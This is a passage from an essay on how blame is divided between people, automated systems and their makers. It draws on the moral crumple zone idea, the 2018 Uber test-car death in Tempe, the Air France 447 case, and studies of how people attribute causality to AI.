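The clerk has become a moral crumple zone, which is the risk Green saw for front-line workers. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human similarly protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, even if nobody planned it. Elish describes what may happen, once something goes wrong, to a person who was already in Woods's double bind.

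One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. A presidential commission described deeper problems with the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that "human error" generally refers to operators' mistakes, although humans also design control rooms.

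Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press reported the overdoses only after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are more likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. She bases this on a few famous cases and their news coverage. These are good evidence of how operators can get blamed, but they can't show how often it happens.

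### The Uber test car in Tempe

Elish opens her article with the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records and cameras.

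| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, then holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looks at the road |
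| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the car did not brake hard, even to reduce the impact.

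Vasquez had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a different phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez therefore had more than nominal control because, unlike the benefit clerk, she could have seen the problem clearly and stopped the car.

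But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It recorded the operators on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test on a closed course, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down significantly. After the crash,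 Uber changed its radars' frequency so that both systems could run together, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

| Party | Could have changed | Has answered for it by |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Whether she was watching the road and ready to brake | Pleading guilty to endangerment and serving three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | The braking delay, the Volvo's disabled brakes, the number of operators and the checks on them | Settling with Herzberg's family and ending its tests in Arizona |
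| The state of Arizona | Whether companies needed approval for their test plans | Receiving criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |

Uber reached a settlement (Fortune, 2019) but never faced a criminal charge. Polk (2019), an Arizona county attorney, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but the letter does not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer told the judge that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

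The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Yet either the Volvo's brakes or an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, so this ranking doesn't follow from how much each party influenced the outcome. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, but a reader who sees one person under "probable cause" is likely to blame that person.

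Vasquez therefore only partly fits Elish's idea. She could have prevented the death, so it was fair to hold her responsible for something. The larger mismatch between control and blame is that Uber made at least four choices that increased the danger, and no court examined whether any of them was a crime. This doesn't prove the prosecutors were wrong, since they have to establish a crime, not just control. But Arizona's legislators should know that another company could make the same choices with little fear of prosecution.

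### A conviction for the companies

Seven years after Elish's article, a court reversed the usual pattern in another of her cases. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected and a pilot had raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, only to return when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. One mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was beginning to replace the sensors.

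On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over a 2009 crash and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The defence had argued that only the pilots' mistakes caused the crash, and that these broke the chain of causation back to the companies. The court rejected this, partly because Air France had not properly trained its crews for the situation they met. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the judges as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. Airbus (2026) announced a further appeal and said the public prosecutor's submissions had supported its side.

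The judges used "solely and entirely responsible" to say who must answer for the deaths, and an investigator should not take it to mean that the pilots had no control. The aircraft was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the trouble began, and lowering the nose would have recovered it. A safety report that left out the pilots' actions because the court did not hold them responsible would lose the best evidence of what their training had lacked.

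### How people divide blame

Unlike the Paris judges, who had years of evidence, most people hear only a short account of an accident, and their judgement can depend on who appears in it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged a person using an AI, the AI itself and sometimes its developer.

When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants rated the user lower as a cause of the harm, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The drop was clearer when the AI had medium agency than when it had little. Participants also judged a developer who ignored test results for profit much like one who ran no tests. If readers of accident reports respond in the same way, they will blame the user more when a report leaves out the developer.

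People who supervise a machine may not shift blame to those who limited their choices. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated autonomous drone in ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and an AI offered some participants all six and others only four, two or one. On average, these groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI and its developer. An investigator who asks the clerk who is to blame may therefore not hear about the manager who designed her screen.

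Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. But people don't always blame the machine less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts two earlier results. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver both made mistakes, whereas Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. The paper also describes a study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. These findings are ratings of invented cases, so an investigator can use them to anticipate how readers may react, but not to determine who deserves the blame.

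### "Failed to" and "teammate"

The wording of a report can create a mismatch between control and blame that the evidence doesn't support. "The clerk failed to notice the wrong income" implies that she could have noticed it. An investigator can check a sentence like this by replacing "failed to" with "could have" and asking whether the result is true. "The clerk could have noticed the wrong income" is false, because her screen didn't show it. "Vasquez could have seen Herzberg" is true, so "failed to" is fair in her case. The check also works for "Uber failed to keep the Volvo's brakes on", though few people would think to write that sentence.

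Words such as "teammate" and "collaboration" cause a different problem. Advait Sarkar, who researches how people use computers, argued in 2023 that calling AI a collaborator gives it credit that belongs to the people whose work went into it, and hides an often exploitative relationship between those people and the companies that sell it. He would call AI a tool or instrument instead.

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson made a related argument the same year in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argued that collaborators have similar standing, with comparable abilities to act on purpose and take responsibility. A machine may have much freedom in how it pursues a goal, but at least one human chose the goal, and that person's interests may differ from those of the person using the machine. An AI "co-worker" usually belongs to the employer. In the benefit office, the program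 serves the manager's aim of clearing the backlog, and calling it the clerk's teammate would hide that.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm defended the word "collaboration". Other philosophers worried about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Nyholm replied that self-driving cars and military robots do act, in a limited sense, but only in collaboration with humans who start, supervise and manage what they do, and that those humans remain responsible. On this view, a report can use the word without assigning the machine any blame.

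Nyholm's argument is a good answer to anyone who says that the machine did it. But the Volvo's supervisors included both Vasquez and the engineers who could change its software, and an investigator who stops at the nearest supervisor will create a moral crumple zone. Sarkar's preferred word, "tool", has the same weakness. People usually blame a carpenter for a bent nail because she controls where each blow of her hammer lands, so if the Volvo was merely Vasquez's tool, the blame would seem to be all hers. Evans, Robbins and Bryson offer the most practical help, because their account leads an investigator to ask who chose the machine's goals.

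### Whether the pair can answer for itself

Some philosophers would hold the combination of person and machine responsible. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argued in 2009 that people and their technology often act together as an "extended agency", and that moral responsibility belongs to the whole. On this view, if a person could not have done something without a machine, it is arbitrary to say that only the person did it.

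Christian List and Philip Pettit set stricter conditions in *Group Agency* (2011). A group can be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its boards and procedures. The Paris court convicted two companies, not their employees.

The benefit office could probably meet them too. It can review its refusals, change the threshold and compensate an applicant. The clerk and the program could not do any of this as a pair. They cannot consider together whether 60 is a fair pass mark, and only the clerk could pay a fine. So an investigator who wants to hold a joint agent responsible should usually choose the organisation. She still has to name the people inside it who had control, or the office may compensate the applicant and keep using the same screen.

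### Centaurs and Minotaurs

Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, proposes labels that are more exact than "team". Each describes how people and AI share a particular decision:

- Pure Human: people decide, and AI stays out of it.
- Centaur: a person directs the work and AI helps.
- Co-equal: either can change the direction of the work.
- Minotaur: AI drives the logic of the work, while people remain inside to supervise, handle exceptions or carry formal responsibility.
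- Pure AI: AI decides without people.

The centaur of Greek myth has a human head and a horse's body, while the Minotaur has a bull's head and a man's body. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke had already used the Minotaur image in 2023 to describe military teams that machines direct. One of Jadad's examples is a hospital where an AI sets the default order for treating patients and clinicians have only limited power to override it.

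The label could warn a hospital director who believes that her clinicians are in charge. Jadad mainly worries that leaders keep saying people are in control after authority has moved, since job titles and sign-offs often stay the same. But Jadad has not tested whether the labels improve decisions, and accepts that the different arrangements may perform equally well.

If an investigator has already mapped who steers, the label "Minotaur" adds little beyond a convenient name, and it may obscure part of what she found. The benefit office is a Minotaur whether the manager sets the threshold at 60 or at 50, and "AI drives the logic" leaves out the person who chose that logic. The questions behind the labels are more useful. Jadad asks who frames the problem, generates options, challenges them, redirects the work, decides and answers for the result. Her map already covers most of these, but she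 could add who challenges the options, because nobody in the benefit office does.

### One finding, written twice

Suppose the investigator has finished her work on the refusal of 3 March. She has tested the office's clerks with 50 planted errors in applicants' incomes, and they caught one. In joint language alone, her finding might read:

> On 3 March, the human-AI team wrongly refused a housing-benefit claim. The team relied on an incorrect income figure and missed the mistake during review. Over the year, clerks and the scoring program together decided 95 per cent of claims correctly. The office should improve how staff and the program work together and train clerks to be more vigilant.

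Every factual statement in it is true. But the applicant could not tell from it whether anyone had been able to catch the error, and the clerk would get training in looking for something her screen doesn't show. Here is the same finding with the parties named:

On 3 March, the office wrongly refused a housing-benefit claim because a member of staff had mistyped the applicant's income, which took her score below the pass mark of 60. He did not know about the mistake, so he influenced the refusal but did not control it. The clerk who signed the refusal had the authority to hold it, but she had no real control over this error because her screen showed the score without the income and she had two minutes for the case. In a test, clerks using the same screen caught 1 of 50 similar errors. The manager chose the screen and the time limit and could have changed both. He received only a monthly count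 of refusals, and there is no evidence that he knew clerks were missing such errors, but he had not arranged for anyone to check. Helpline staff had heard about mistyped incomes from other applicants, but the manager had given them no way to put a letter on hold. The office gave the clerk a written warning and asked the manager for no explanation. It should withdraw the warning and reconsider the claim. The manager should explain the time limit, show clerks the income figures and let the helpline hold letters, then repeat the test and publish the number of errors that clerks catch.
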